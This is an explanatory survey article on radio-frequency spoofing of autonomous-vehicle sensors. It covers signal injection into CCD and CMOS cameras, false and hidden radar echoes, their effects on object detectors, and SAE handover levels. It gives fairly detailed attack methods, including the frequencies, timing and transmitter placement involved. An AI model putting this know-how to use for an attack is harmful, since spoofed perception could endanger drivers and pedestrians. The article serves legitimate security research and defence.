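# Radio-frequency spoofing of AI sensor pipelines and forced handover to human control

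## What sensor spoofing is and how a perception pipeline works

Sensor spoofing makes a sensor report a false measurement that looks valid. Self-steering cars, drones and robots depend on cameras, radar and other sensors, and on software trained to find roads, vehicles and people in the data. Radio signals from outside can disturb that data. The machine may then act on false information about its surroundings, or a safety check may detect the problem and hand control to a person. Security researchers study both outcomes, and whether keeping a manufacturer's model secret makes the weakness harder to exploit or only harder to find and repair.

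In a hypothetical attack, a car is driving itself along a motorway while the person in the driver's seat reads. A transmitter close to the car induces voltages in the cable between the front camera and its computer. Bands of false colour run across the image, and the vehicle ahead drops out of the list of detected objects. The camera chip also has covered pixels, which should stay near a fixed dark level because no light reaches them. The interference makes these pixels too bright, so the image fails a check on their level. The automated system slows the car and sounds an alert, and the person has to stop reading and drive.

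The case is a composite. In *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) produced the colour bands and tested the check on covered pixels. They worked on a laboratory bench, with a hobbyist's single-board computer in place of a car and the antenna 5 to 20 centimetres away, and their experiment did not include a handover. The ending follows a worked example by SAE International (2021), the engineering association whose vocabulary for driving automation is the common reference. In that example, a radar fails, and the system alerts the person in the driver's seat and keeps driving at reduced speed for several seconds until the person takes over.

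### Jamming, spoofing and signal injection

Jamming overwhelms a receiver or sensor with interference so that it loses the true signal. A jammed satellite receiver can't calculate its position, which is easy to detect. Jamming can be harder to notice in a radar, where the echo of one real car may be lost in the noise while the sensor keeps working. Spoofing makes a sensor produce output that looks normal but is wrong.

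An attacker can use signal injection for either purpose. The attacker induces voltages from outside in the sensor's circuits or cables, whose metal traces and wires act as unintended antennas. In *Signal Injection Attacks against CCD Image Sensors* (2021), Köhler, Baker and Martinovic used this method to change the brightness of individual pixels in CCD chips, which are image sensors found in scientific and military equipment, and to disrupt automatic barcode scanning. *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2025) describes structured colour strips in CMOS chips, the far more common type, and measures how much they degrade several object-detection models.

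Printed patches and projected light differ from radio interference because they change the scene itself, as when someone puts a sticker on a stop sign or projects an image onto the road. The camera records that scene correctly, and the error arises later, in the model. Radio interference corrupts the recording. It needs no access to the stop sign and no line of sight to the lens, since radio waves pass through many materials, but the attacker seems to have less range and control, judging by the 20 centimetres on the bench. *Understanding Impacts of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Object Detection* (2024) instead separates patches from all physical signals, which groups light with ultrasound and radio waves. Classifying attacks by their effect on the camera's recording is more useful for following a signal through a vehicle.

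### The sensors

A camera chip is a grid of light-sensitive elements. Each element sits under a red, green or blue filter and accumulates charge in proportion to the light that reaches it. The chip converts the charges to numbers row by row and sends them down a cable to a processor, which fills in the two missing colours of every pixel from its neighbours. The bands in the opening case appeared because interference destroyed whole rows in transit, which made the processor reconstruct the wrong colours. Cameras are cheap and capture the detail a model needs to tell a pedestrian from a post, but they work poorly in the dark and do not measure distance directly.

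Radar transmits radio waves and times their echoes. Most car radars are FMCW radars (frequency-modulated continuous wave), which sweep their frequency steadily upward and compare the returning signal with the one going out. An echo that has travelled farther lags farther behind the sweep. For a stationary object at distance *d*, a sweep rate *S* and the speed of light *c*, the difference in frequency is

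*f* = 2*dS* / *c*

and the radar solves this for *d*. An imitation echo that arrives a tenth of a microsecond late therefore puts the object 15 metres too far away. Radar also measures speed, from the shift in frequency that motion causes, and it keeps working in fog and rain. It resolves angles more coarsely than a camera or a lidar does.

Lidar also times echoes, but it uses infrared laser pulses. It produces a cloud of points, each with three coordinates, often covering the full circle around the vehicle. The depth readings are precise, but a lidar registers any pulse that looks like its own returns, so an attacker with a well-timed laser can add points where there is nothing. Radio interference can also reach a lidar's electronics.

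A motion sensor, or inertial measurement unit, tracks acceleration and rotation. A vehicle can estimate its position for a while without outside help by adding up small movements from a known starting point. Drones need the sensor just to stay level, and the open-source autopilot PX4 can run its stabilising loop 400 times a second. The sensor takes in no signal from its surroundings, so an attacker has to disturb its moving parts with sound or its circuits with interference.

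Satellite navigation (GNSS), such as GPS or Galileo, supplies an absolute position. The receiver computes this position from the arrival times of satellite signals, which are very faint when they reach the ground. Forged signals can shift the computed position or the receiver's clock.

### From measurement to motion

The perception stack, a set of mostly learned models, turns this data into objects, distances and free space. For each object in a camera image, it typically outputs a box, a label such as "car", and a confidence score. From a lidar's point cloud, it produces three-dimensional boxes. *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), a survey of 48 studies by Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), describes two stages after perception. Planning works out where the vehicle is, predicts where other road users will go and chooses a path. Control converts the path into steering, acceleration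 and braking. Each stage treats the previous stage's output as correct, so a false object in the perception output can make the vehicle brake.

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), whose survey of 121 papers is also titled *SoK*, stress that a successful attack on one component does not guarantee harm to the vehicle, because the error has to survive every later stage of the pipeline. Whether it does depends largely on sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors into one estimate. For example, fusion may discard a phantom object, one that the system reports although nothing is there, if it appears in the radar data but the camera shows an empty lane. The vehicle's design also matters. Self-driving cars need to know their position to within a lane, so they rely heavily on fusion and detailed maps, while many drones and ground robots plan around obstacles using data from their local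 sensors.

Both surveys describe a pipeline of separate modules. Some newer vehicles instead use a single learned model to go from camera image to driving decision, which leaves engineers fewer intermediate points at which to insert a test. Zhang, Luo and colleagues exclude these designs from their analysis, which limits how far their conclusions apply to such vehicles.

### Where a deception can succeed

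Kortz, Natarajkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Spoofing Wireless Sensing with Metasurface-based Physical Deepfakes*, give a general description of sensing that makes it possible to compare very different attacks. They write it as a chain:

*X* → *Y* → *M* → *f* → *X̂*

Here *X* is the physical event, such as a person walking across a room, and *Y* is the signal that reaches the sensor. The sensor turns *Y* into a measurement *M*. Software extracts features *f* from *M*, such as the frequency shifts that a moving body causes, and a classifier uses them to infer the event *X̂*. If all goes well, *X̂* equals *X*. In a car, *X* might be a braking lorry, *Y* the light entering the lens, *M* the raw image, *f* the patterns that a neural network computes from it, and *X̂* the output "lorry, 40 metres ahead".

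Suppose an attacker wants the system to infer some other event, which is not taking place. The deception can succeed at three depths:

- **Inference.** The final answer is the one that a genuine occurrence of the false event would have produced. The data leading up to it may look like nothing on earth.
- **Features.** The extracted features approximately match those of the false event, so a classifier that works from these features has little to go on.
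- **Measurement.** The raw measurement differs from a genuine recording of the false event by no more than a tolerance *δ*, which reflects how accurately the sensor measures in the first place.

The colour bands in the opening case clearly fail at the measurement level, because no real motorway looks like that. They can still succeed at the inference level if the detector reports an empty lane where there is a car. A sticker on a sign also works at the inference level, but it leaves the measurement close to the real scene and exploits a quirk of the classifier.

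An attack that succeeds at the measurement level is much worse for the defender. Kortz and colleagues point out that it would fool even a perfect classifier, and that no downstream check working from *M* alone can expose it. A defence needs another source of information, such as a second sensor or covered pixels that the scene cannot brighten. The attacker needs to know how the sensor measures and how signals travel around it, but nothing about the software behind it. Keeping a model closed, by withholding its weights, code or both from outsiders, may therefore hinder an attack that exploits the classifier's quirks but not one that reproduces the measurement.

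It is unclear how often anyone can reach that level against a vehicle. Kortz and colleagues say that the chain applies equally to cameras, lidar and radar, but their experiments used an electronically adjustable radio reflector against indoor wireless sensing and assumed that nothing else happens in the room during the attack. A moving car's surroundings keep changing, and its sensors measure them along with the false ones.

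The depth of a deception is separate from the attacker's point of entry. The radio reflector acts between *X* and *Y*, before the signal reaches the sensor. Injection into a camera cable acts between *Y* and *M*, after the light has become electric charge. This difference will matter for the checks, because a test of the sensor's circuits can detect the cable attack but not the reflector.

### Automation levels and "manual override"

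The result of a failed check depends on who was driving. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026) sorts driving automation into six levels. The current edition, from September 2026, has new short descriptions that make the differences clearer, but the table uses the names from the 2021 edition, which remain common. The last column describes the fallback, which is what happens when the automated system can no longer drive as intended.

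| Level | Name (2021) | What the system does | Who handles the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | At most warns or intervenes for a moment | The driver, who drives throughout |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Steers or controls speed | The driver, who supervises throughout |
| 2 | Partial | Steers and controls speed | The driver, who supervises throughout |
| 3 | Conditional | Drives, under defined conditions | A person who responds to an alert or an evident malfunction |
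| 4 | High | Drives, under defined conditions | The system |
| 5 | Full | Drives wherever a person could | The system |

An automation level applies to the feature in use at a given moment, so the same car can operate at Level 2 in town and Level 3 in a motorway jam. The level also describes the role the design assigns to a person, so someone who ignores the road at Level 1 is still the driver. *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation, what does it take* (Božović, 2026) places the American company Waymo's robotaxis at Level 4.

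Reports that interference "forced a vehicle into manual override" can mean different things in this scheme. The simplest meaning is a takeover request, in which the system alerts a person to resume control. SAE calls this a "request to intervene" and uses the term only for Level 3, where the system can keep driving for at least several seconds after the alert. Lower levels don't provide this margin. In another SAE example, a Level 1 steering feature loses a camera, displays a malfunction message and switches off at the same instant, so the driver must steer immediately.

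A driver may also intervene when no check has raised an alarm, because the car brakes for no reason or drifts towards the verge. The person is then the last safeguard. At Levels 1 and 2, the driver is supposed to be watching for such errors. A Level 3 user doesn't have to watch, but must be receptive to alarms and to malfunctions they can feel, such as a burst tyre, which is SAE International's example. A spoofed reading produces no jolt until the car has acted on it, so a Level 3 user has little chance of stepping in early.

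At Level 4, the system does not need a human to take over. It tries to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state, which may mean pulling onto the shoulder or stopping in the lane. Its designers may have blocked passengers from taking the controls because a sudden takeover could cause a crash. Humans then get involved remotely, after the vehicle stops. A remote assistant gives the vehicle information or a new route but leaves the driving to the system, while a remote driver steers and brakes in real time over a wireless link. In one example from the standard, a Level 4 vehicle stops for a large object in its lane until a remote assistant identifies it as an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed. The assistant relies on the vehicle's own cameras, so if interference has corrupted their images, the assistant sees the same false picture.

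## Injecting false patterns into cameras by radio

The type of image sensor largely determines how much radio interference can falsify a camera's picture. Researchers have used interference to insert chosen pictures, such as a car that is not there, into the images of CCD cameras. Cars mostly use CMOS sensors, in which interference has so far produced stripes, noise and shifted colours. These distortions are enough to make object detectors miss vehicles and report people who do not exist.

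### Unintended antennas

Radio waves push electric charge back and forth in any conductor they meet, so a camera's cable and circuit traces can act as antennas. The resulting voltage adds to the one that carries the image. The response peaks at certain frequencies, which depend on the conductor's length and layout. A weak signal at one of these frequencies can therefore induce a larger voltage than a strong signal at another frequency.

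Jiang, Long and colleagues (2026), who reviewed more than 80 studies of deliberate interference in yet another survey titled *SoK*, write the effect as a sum:

*V*(*t*) = *V*<sub>true</sub>(*t*) + *T*(*V*<sub>adv</sub>(*t*))

Here *V*<sub>true</sub> is the voltage that the circuit should carry, and *V*<sub>adv</sub> is the signal at the attacker's antenna. The function *T* describes what remains of that signal after it travels through the air and the casing into the wire. A converter then turns *V* into a number, but it cannot separate the two terms. To disrupt the device, the attacker only has to make the second term large enough to spoil the measurement. To control the device, the attacker has to produce the right voltage at the right moment, which requires knowing the device's internal timing.

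Most electronic products must pass electromagnetic compatibility tests, which check that a device neither disturbs nearby devices nor fails because of them. Zhang and colleagues point out that these standards address accidental interference, and that cameras with the usual shielding, filtering and grounding have still failed under a deliberate signal. An attacker can search for the frequencies at which a particular camera is vulnerable, which everyday devices rarely hit by chance. *GhostShot* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that cameras attacked in a shielded chamber showed no similar interference from other electronics when used outside the chamber. Field strength alone does not reliably predict whether a camera will be disrupted. *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition* (Fitzsimmons and Czajka, 2026) describes corrupting a phone camera's output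 with a magnetic field no stronger than a household hairdryer's, although the electric field was several times stronger than the hairdryer's. The hairdryer does not disrupt the camera because its field alternates far too slowly.

Better shielding helps, but a camera needs an opening for light. Köhler and colleagues note that a fine metal mesh across the opening would degrade the image and still let some interference through. Shielding also traps heat, which adds noise in a CCD. Jiang, Long and colleagues observe that electronics are also moving toward energy-saving designs, which run at lower voltages and leave a smaller margin between signal and interference.

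### Chosen pictures on CCD sensors

In a CCD, all pixels collect light at the same time, but the chip has only one measuring circuit. Registers pass the charges along like buckets in a line, row by row, until each one reaches that circuit. Köhler and colleagues trace the weakness to this design. The charges travel a long way in analogue form, which gives interference many places to enter, and the amplifier comes at the end, so it magnifies whatever has entered. Because the pixels arrive in a fixed order, a burst at a given instant changes one particular pixel. Its brightness becomes

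*Y* = *α*(*C*<sub>l</sub> + *C*<sub>m</sub>)

where *C*<sub>l</sub> is the charge from light, *C*<sub>m</sub> the charge from interference and *α* the amplifier's gain.

Even a steady radio wave produces a pattern. The wave usually oscillates faster than the converter takes its measurements, and regular snapshots of a fast oscillation can look exactly like a slow one. The wheels of a carriage in an old film seem to creep or turn backwards for the same reason. Engineers call the slow imitation an alias, and its frequency is

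*f*<sub>alias</sub> = |*f*<sub>in</sub> − *N*·*f*<sub>s</sub>|

with *f*<sub>in</sub> for the frequency of the interference, *f*<sub>s</sub> for the number of pixels measured per second, and *N* for the whole number that makes the result smallest.

Take an invented camera with 1,000 rows of 1,000 pixels that records 20 images a second. It measures 20 million pixels a second, so *f*<sub>s</sub> is 20 MHz. Small changes in the interference then have very different effects:

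| Interference | Alias | Effect on the image |
|---|---|---|
| 60 MHz | 0 | The whole image becomes brighter or darker |
| 60.0001 MHz | 100 Hz | Five light and five dark horizontal bands, because the alias completes five cycles per image |
| 60.1 MHz | 100 kHz | Five light and five dark vertical stripes, because the alias completes five cycles per row |
| 70 MHz | 10 MHz | Neighbouring pixels shift in opposite directions, which changes the colours |

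The last row follows from the colour filters. Neighbouring pixels in a row measure different colours, such as red and green, so raising one pixel's value and lowering the other's tints the image.

To produce a picture instead of stripes, an attacker keeps the interference at a multiple of the pixel rate, 60 MHz in the example, and varies its strength from one pixel to the next. Köhler and colleagues, who introduced the attack in 2021, used a related method to insert a conference banner into the image of a camera inside a dark, shielded box, with the antenna 3 centimetres away. Google's image-recognition service correctly recognized the words on the banner. Because the team assumed that an attacker cannot see the camera's output, they could not align the signal with the start of an image, so the picture landed in an arbitrary place and could spread over two consecutive images.

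The attack on barcodes used random noise, so it needed no such precision. The scanner normally found more than 99% of the codes at adequate exposure, but noise barely visible in the image cut the detection rate to 1% in the worst setting. Longer exposures made the attack less effective because they increased the contrast between the bars and the background.

*GhostShot* removed several of these limits. Ren and colleagues used the camera's own faint electromagnetic emissions to time their signal, which let them choose where the picture appeared. They also found that the phase of the wave, its position in the cycle at the moment of measurement, determines whether a pixel becomes brighter or darker. Köhler and colleagues could only brighten pixels. With a frequency like the 70 MHz in the example and a suitable phase for each row, Ren's team could also choose colours.

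They tested the method on 15 commercial CCD cameras in their original metal cases, nine analogue security cameras and six digital ones. The team injected coloured patterns into all 15 and found usable frequencies for black-and-white patterns on ten. They could raise pixel brightness by 114 to 156 steps on a 255-step scale on the analogue cameras, but only by 41 to 103 on the digital ones. The injected picture adds to the real scene rather than replacing it, so pixels that are already bright can't be made much brighter.

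The team got its most striking results with one representative analogue camera, placed 7 centimetres from the antenna and facing a monitor in the shielded chamber. They injected cars and people into 60 dimly lit scenes, and three object detectors found 96.7% to 100% of these phantom objects. The dim scenes helped the attack because bright shapes stand out against them. In a test of fire detection, the team added flames to pictures without a fire and covered real fires with stripes. Accuracy fell from about 80% to between 15% and 21%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, because the attack reversed most of the answers. More than ten scanning systems also decoded QR codes that existed only in the interference.

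These pictures are the closest camera injection has come to a false measurement that looks genuine. However, Ren and colleagues could not control how saturated the colours were, and they could inject greys or colours but not both at once. They also saw no similar effect on CMOS cameras.

### Lost rows and slipped colours on CMOS sensors

A CMOS sensor has a measuring circuit in every pixel, so interference is much less likely to mix with the charge before amplification. Köhler and colleagues tested two CMOS cameras at 3 centimetres and could not inject anything. They concluded that the weakness comes from the CCD design, but left open whether other attacks on CMOS cameras might work.

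In *GlitchHiker*, Jiang, Ji and colleagues (2023) found that radio interference can enter a camera through the cable between its sensor and processor. Owners of phones and hobbyist cameras had complained online for years about unexplained purple stripes in their pictures. The team reproduced the stripes on a bench with a small camera module. They applied interference at three points between sensor and processor, shielding the other two each time, and the stripes appeared only when they targeted the cable.

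The cable sends each row of the image as a packet of digital data over pairs of wires. The two wires in a pair carry opposite voltages, and the receiver takes the difference, which cancels any interference that affects both wires equally. The team's signal affected them unequally, so some bits arrived wrong. The receiver detected the errors using a checksum, a number computed from the packet's contents, then discarded the whole row and stored the next intact row in its place. The team established this with the help of public driver code and confirmed it from raw image files that were too short.

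Dropping a damaged row sounds harmless, but it upsets the colours. On the sensor, rows of blue and green filters alternate with rows of green and red ones, in an arrangement known as the Bayer pattern, and the processor assigns a colour to each number purely by its position. Suppose a camera films a lawn whose true values are 40 for red, 120 for green and 40 for blue. Interference destroys rows 2 and 5. The first four places in memory, shown here for four columns, then contain the following:

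| Place in memory | Sensor row stored there | Values | Colours assigned by position | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 40, 120, 40, 120 | blue, green, blue, green | Correct |
| 2 | 3 | 40, 120, 40, 120 | green, red, green, red | Green too low, red too high |
| 3 | 4 | 120, 40, 120, 40 | blue, green, blue, green | Blue too high, green too low |
| 4 | 6 | 120, 40, 120, 40 | green, red, green, red | Correct |

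In places 2 and 3, the processor gets 120 for red, 40 for green and 120 for blue, so the grass turns magenta. Losing row 2 moved every row below it up one place, so the processor assigned their values to the wrong colours. Losing row 5 moved the remaining rows up again and restored the correct colours, so the discoloured stripe lies between the two lost rows. Losing two neighbouring rows would have left the colours intact. On a colour chart, Jiang and colleagues saw green fields turn purple and red fields turn green. Grey fields stayed grey because their values are the same in all three colours.

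Lost rows also make the image too short. The memory still holds the end of the previous image, which fills the gap at the bottom. If the interference destroys many rows, or the marker that ends an image, parts of two images appear in one. Zhang and colleagues also describe interference on the cable corrupting the values of individual pixels, which then appear as noisy dots.

Jiang and colleagues created stripes on purpose by detecting the start of each image from the cable's magnetic emissions and timing short bursts to match. They could set the number, width and position of the stripes. All eight camera systems they tested were vulnerable: three hobbyist boards, two dashboard cameras, a home security camera, a door-access camera and a phone.

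The team then pointed three of the cameras at driving scenes on a monitor, added one stripe to each image and ran four object detectors. The attack's success rate, averaged over the three cameras, ranged from 82.7% against YOLO v3 to 98.5% against Faster R-CNN. An image counted as a success if at least one object vanished, appeared or changed its label. Street scenes contain many objects, so the rate for any particular one, such as the vehicle ahead, will be lower. On average, objects vanished in 77.2% of the images, new ones appeared in 60.0%, and labels changed in 27.8%. The attack was somewhat less successful against two face detectors, at 80.4% and 76.3%, and the stripes removed faces far more often than they created them.

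A purple stripe sometimes makes the detector report a person who isn't there, because it alters the patterns that the detector responds to. In most of the experiments, the attacker could not choose which object appeared or vanished, but the team produced a few effects it had chosen by simulating many stripe positions on a recorded image, finding one that worked and reproducing it on the bench. In one case the detector missed a truck, and in another it identified a traffic light as a stop sign. To do this on a road, the attacker would need the camera's current image, precise timing and new calculations as the scene changed. The camera's automatic exposure was another difficulty, because it shifted the colours away from those in the simulation.

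In one test in a vehicle, the team fixed a small transmitter to the back of a dashboard camera and fed the recordings to Faster R-CNN, which missed cars and detected a person and a train that were not there. The camera recorded the road but was not used to drive the vehicle.

### Newer patterns on CMOS sensors

Interference can also change colours on a CMOS sensor without causing lost rows. *Rainbow Artifacts* describes translucent red, green and blue bands that appear without any packet loss. The interference probably acts on the pixels before their values are digitised, although the study did not establish the mechanism. If so, the packets contain false values but arrive undamaged, so a checksum on the cable cannot detect the attack, though a check on the chip's covered pixels might.

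In the experiment, a hobbyist camera on a bench captured 93 street scenes shown on a screen, with the antenna about 5 centimetres from the cable. Four versions of the YOLO detector normally found 71% to 77% of the labelled objects, but only 51% to 61% under attack. Faster R-CNN barely changed, from 74.2% to 73.5%, and a third type of detector, DETR, dropped from 74.5% to 70.2%. In the experiment with purple stripes, Faster R-CNN had been the most fragile of the four detectors tested. The two experiments measured success differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a detector's resistance to one pattern is a poor predictor of its resistance to another.

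The phone experiment by Fitzsimmons and Czajka supports the same conclusion. Without opening or modifying the phone, they held a wire loop within 3 centimetres of its front camera and showed the camera faces of 50 people on a laptop screen. Vertical coloured bars drifted across the images, apparently because the interference disturbed the readout timing. They then measured how often seven face-recognition models failed to match two images of the same person.

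At the strictest threshold, the failure rate of the model based on DINOv3, a general-purpose image model from Meta, rose from almost zero to 100%, and that of the commercial product VeriLook rose from zero to 22%. Two models trained with ArcFace, a method that forces the representations of different people far apart, had no failures. The remaining three models became only slightly worse on average. Fitzsimmons and Czajka recommend ArcFace as the best defence, although one of the three models that became slightly worse also uses it. They suspect that this model is too small to benefit fully. They compared frames from the same clip, whereas a phone compares a new image with a stored, clean one, so the failure rates may differ in actual use.

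Attackers may gain more control over the patterns they inject into CMOS cameras. *CamPI* (2026) describes fine-grained stripes that an attacker can shape by injecting a signal into a camera's power supply instead of its image path. These are still only stripes, and producing a chosen picture is much harder on a CMOS sensor than on a CCD. In a CCD, a slightly higher voltage makes a pixel slightly brighter, so an attacker can build up a picture by varying the voltage. A CMOS sensor sends pixel values as numbers in packets, where a stray voltage flips bits and may cause the receiver to discard the row. To send a false picture along the cable, the attacker would presumably have to flip the right bits and keep the checksum valid. Interfering with the pixels themselves, which seems to be how the rainbow bands arise, avoids that obstacle, but nobody has yet used it to inject an image of a car.

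### What stripes do to driving models

Stripes can do harm without forming a picture. In *Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?*, Liao, Yan and colleagues (2025) measured their effect on 10,000 images from BDD100K, a public collection of driving scenes. The team simulated the stripes rather than attacking a camera, using a program that swaps colour values in selected rows, as the loss of rows would do. They propose using the resulting images to build more robust models.

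The simulation program was checked against 300 images from real attacks carried out on a test bench. About a dozen object detectors lost similar amounts of accuracy on the real and simulated stripes, and a statistical test found no significant difference. With so few detectors, the test could have missed a moderate difference, but the simulation seems good enough to estimate how much accuracy a model loses.

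The main experiment used three models that each detect vehicles and mark the part of the image where the car may drive. The table gives the relative loss in accuracy compared with clean images. Each range covers different kinds of weather, road and time of day.

| Severity | Stripes per image | Loss in vehicle detection | Loss in marking the drivable area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 1 to 6 | 8% to 22% | 1% to 3% |
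| Moderate | 7 to 12 | 34% to 53% | 5% to 8% |
| Severe | 13 to 20 | 56% to 71% | 11% to 14% |

Vehicle detection fell most on motorways at every level of severity. Liao and colleagues suggest that cluttered city streets push the models to rely on finer details, which makes them harder to mislead. Vehicles on a motorway are also often far away and therefore small in the image, which may contribute to the difference.

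The smaller losses in the last column can still reflect serious errors, because the score averages over the whole image. In one example, the model marked the oncoming lane as drivable. In another, much of the road ahead disappeared from the drivable area, which could make a car brake or swerve. All three models used only the camera. A car that also has radar, or compares each image with the previous ones, may recover from some of these errors.

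### How close the transmitter must be

None of these experiments placed the antenna much more than half a metre from the camera. Ren and colleagues measured the effect on a CCD camera out to 60 centimetres and found that it weakened steadily with distance. Köhler and colleagues reached about 50 centimetres without an amplifier. The CMOS experiments used shorter distances. Jiang and colleagues reached the 30 centimetres often associated with *GlitchHiker* by using a directional antenna and an exposed camera module. With their standard set-up, the limit was about 8 centimetres for the three open boards and between 1.5 and 7.5 centimetres for the five cameras in sealed cases.

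More power would extend the range, but the cost rises quickly. Ren and colleagues use the standard formula for radio links, in which the power needed for the same effect grows with the square of the distance:

*P* = *P*<sub>0</sub>(*d* / *d*<sub>0</sub>)<sup>2</sup>

An attack that works from 7 centimetres would need 10,000 times the power from 7 metres, roughly the distance from a verge to a passing car. This is probably an underestimate, because the formula applies at distances well beyond the wavelength, which was metres long in most of these tests, and fields fall off faster close to an antenna. A directional antenna would make up for part of the loss. A very strong signal can also overexpose the image or break the connection to the camera, which would be closer to jamming than to spoofing, and it may disturb other electronics nearby.

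Timing is another obstacle at long range. The attacks that controlled the position of a pattern relied on the camera's own emissions for timing, and these are faint even a few centimetres away. With enough power, a roadside attacker might still add stripes at random positions, but could hardly place a phantom car in the right lane. The researchers in these studies tried neither attack on a moving vehicle, and they did not test any camera that a production car uses to drive itself.

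For now, a realistic attacker has to get a transmitter onto the vehicle. Jiang and colleagues suggest that someone could hide a small one next to the camera during a car wash or a repair and switch it on remotely later. The same access would let an attacker cover the lens or damage the cable, but the system or the owner may notice those faults before the next trip. A hidden transmitter leaves the camera working normally until it is switched on. A robotaxi offers more opportunities to plant one than a private car in a garage, because it carries strangers without a driver to watch them.

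## False echoes in radar and radar imaging

An attacker can reach a radar from much farther away than a camera, because a radar has an antenna to receive radio waves and the signal doesn't have to leak into a cable, as it does with a camera. The camera attacks worked over little more than half a metre, while researchers have fed false echoes to a radar from more than 100 metres away outdoors. The harder task is to make a false echo agree with everything else the radar measures, including speed, direction and signal strength.

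### Measuring distance

An FMCW radar mixes the returning echo with the sweep it is sending, which produces a much slower oscillation at the difference frequency *f*. From this and the sweep rate *S*, it calculates the distance:

*d* = *cf* / 2*S*

Take an invented radar that raises its frequency by 10 MHz every microsecond. The echo from a car 60 metres ahead returns after 0.4 microseconds, by which time the sweep has climbed 4 MHz. The radar measures this difference and reports a distance of 60 metres. An attacker in that car now sends back a copy of the sweep with an extra delay *τ*. The radar can't tell extra waiting from extra travel, so it reports a phantom object that is farther away than the car by

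Δ*d* = *cτ* / 2

The formula halves the distance because the radar assumes that the signal travelled out and back. A delay of 200 nanoseconds raises the difference frequency to 6 MHz and puts the phantom at 90 metres, 30 metres too far away. The attacker's timing therefore has to be very precise. Hunt, Angell and colleagues (2023) point out in *MadRadar* that an error of 20 nanoseconds displaces the phantom by 3 metres.

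A delay can only make an object seem farther away, since an attacker can't return a signal before it arrives. To make a phantom seem closer, an attacker can predict the radar's next sweep and transmit an imitation early, or return the radar's own signal at a slightly higher frequency. In the example, raising the frequency by 2 MHz halves the difference frequency and moves the phantom to 30 metres.

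### Speed and direction

A car moves too little during one sweep for the radar to measure its speed from the change in distance. At 10 metres per second, it covers 0.2 millimetres in 20 microseconds. But car radars commonly use wavelengths of about 4 millimetres, so this movement changes the round trip by a tenth of a wavelength and shifts the phase of the echo by 36 degrees. The radar sends a rapid series of sweeps, often 256, and calculates the speed from the phase shift Δ*φ* between one sweep and the next:

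*v* = *λ*Δ*φ* / 4π*T*

Here *λ* is the wavelength and *T* is the time from one sweep to the next. The radar then arranges the echoes in a grid of distance against speed, where each object forms a peak.

To fake a speed, an attacker must control the phase from sweep to sweep. The phantom's distance must also change at the speed it appears to have. If it seems to approach at 10 metres per second, it must be half a metre closer 50 milliseconds later, or software that tracks objects over time may reject it. Its echo should also grow stronger as it approaches. In *Spoofing Attacks Against Vehicular FMCW Radar* (2021), Komissarov and Wool faked distance and speed together so that the phantom obeyed the physics of vehicle motion. However, their two radios were connected by 15-metre cables, according to *mmSpoof* (2023), in which Vennam, Jain and colleagues presented an attack without such a connection.

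Direction is harder to fake because it depends on where the attacker is. A radar has several receiving antennas side by side. An echo from the left reaches the left antenna slightly earlier, and the radar calculates the angle from the resulting phase differences. A signal from a single transmitter arrives from that transmitter's position, however well the attacker times it. Vennam and colleagues give the example of a car 50 metres away at an angle of 30 degrees. They can make it appear 10 metres away, but the angle remains 30 degrees, so the phantom is 5 metres to the side, outside the victim's lane on most roads. To block the lane with a phantom, the attacker has to be almost straight ahead or behind.

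Some researchers have found ways around this restriction. *Who is in Control?* (2020) considers an attack from several roadside transmitters whose operators know the radar's sweep in advance but not its perception software. *Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing* (2022) reports over-the-air attacks on automotive-grade radars that created several moving phantoms at angles the attacker chose.

### Hiding a car and moving it

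Noise from ordinary surroundings also produces small peaks in the grid. To separate them from objects, a radar usually compares each cell with the average level of the cells around it and reports only those well above that average. The threshold therefore rises in noisy surroundings, which keeps false alarms rare. The radar then groups neighbouring detections into objects.

Jamming exploits this threshold by using strong noise to raise it across the whole grid, so that real cars no longer stand out. Vennam and colleagues consider such an attack easy to detect because the radar obviously stops working. In a subtler attack, Hunt and colleagues send an echo with the same distance and speed as a real car, but blur it over a few metres and a small range of speeds. This raises the threshold around the car just enough to hide it, while the rest of the grid remains almost unchanged. They argue that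 a monitor of the overall noise level would probably miss the attack.

An attacker can combine this localised jamming with spoofing, which adds a phantom to the grid. The real car disappears and a false one appears elsewhere, so the car seems to have moved. Hunt and colleagues' claim to be the first to remove objects from an FMCW radar's output is doubtful, because *Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing* reported using noise to remove physical objects a year earlier.

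### Two attacks outdoors

The device in *mmSpoof* receives the radar's signal, shifts its frequency, amplifies it and sends it back. Because the returned signal already has the right timing, the device doesn't have to match the radar's clock, and the false echo pauses whenever the radar does.

One frequency shift changes both the distance and the speed that the radar reports, which makes it hard to set them separately. Vennam and colleagues solved this by using the radar's limited speed range, in which readings beyond the maximum start again at the minimum. As they gradually increased the shift, the speed reading repeatedly cycled through its whole range, while the distance changed by only about 30 centimetres per cycle. They could therefore set the distance with large changes in the shift and adjust the speed with small ones.

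The team tested the device outdoors against a commercial radar that operated in a lower frequency band than the latest car radars. They first kept the radar and device stationary, at distances of 30 to 100 metres. They then mounted the radar on a moving car, left the device on a tripod and tried to add 30 metres to the true distance and 2 metres per second to the true speed. The median error was 1.8% for distance and 2.7% for speed, and the largest distance error was 7.2%. The paper reports these results as "success rates" of 98.23% and 97.34%, which measure how accurately the team placed the phantom, not how often attacks succeeded.

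Both devices estimate the radar's settings from its signal, so the attacker doesn't need to know them in advance. *MadRadar* offers more options: after observing six of the radar's measurement cycles, it predicts when the next one will begin and can then add, hide or move objects in the radar's readings. However, the attacker has to know the position and speed of the victim, and of any car they want to hide. *mmSpoof* can shift the readings by a chosen amount without that knowledge.

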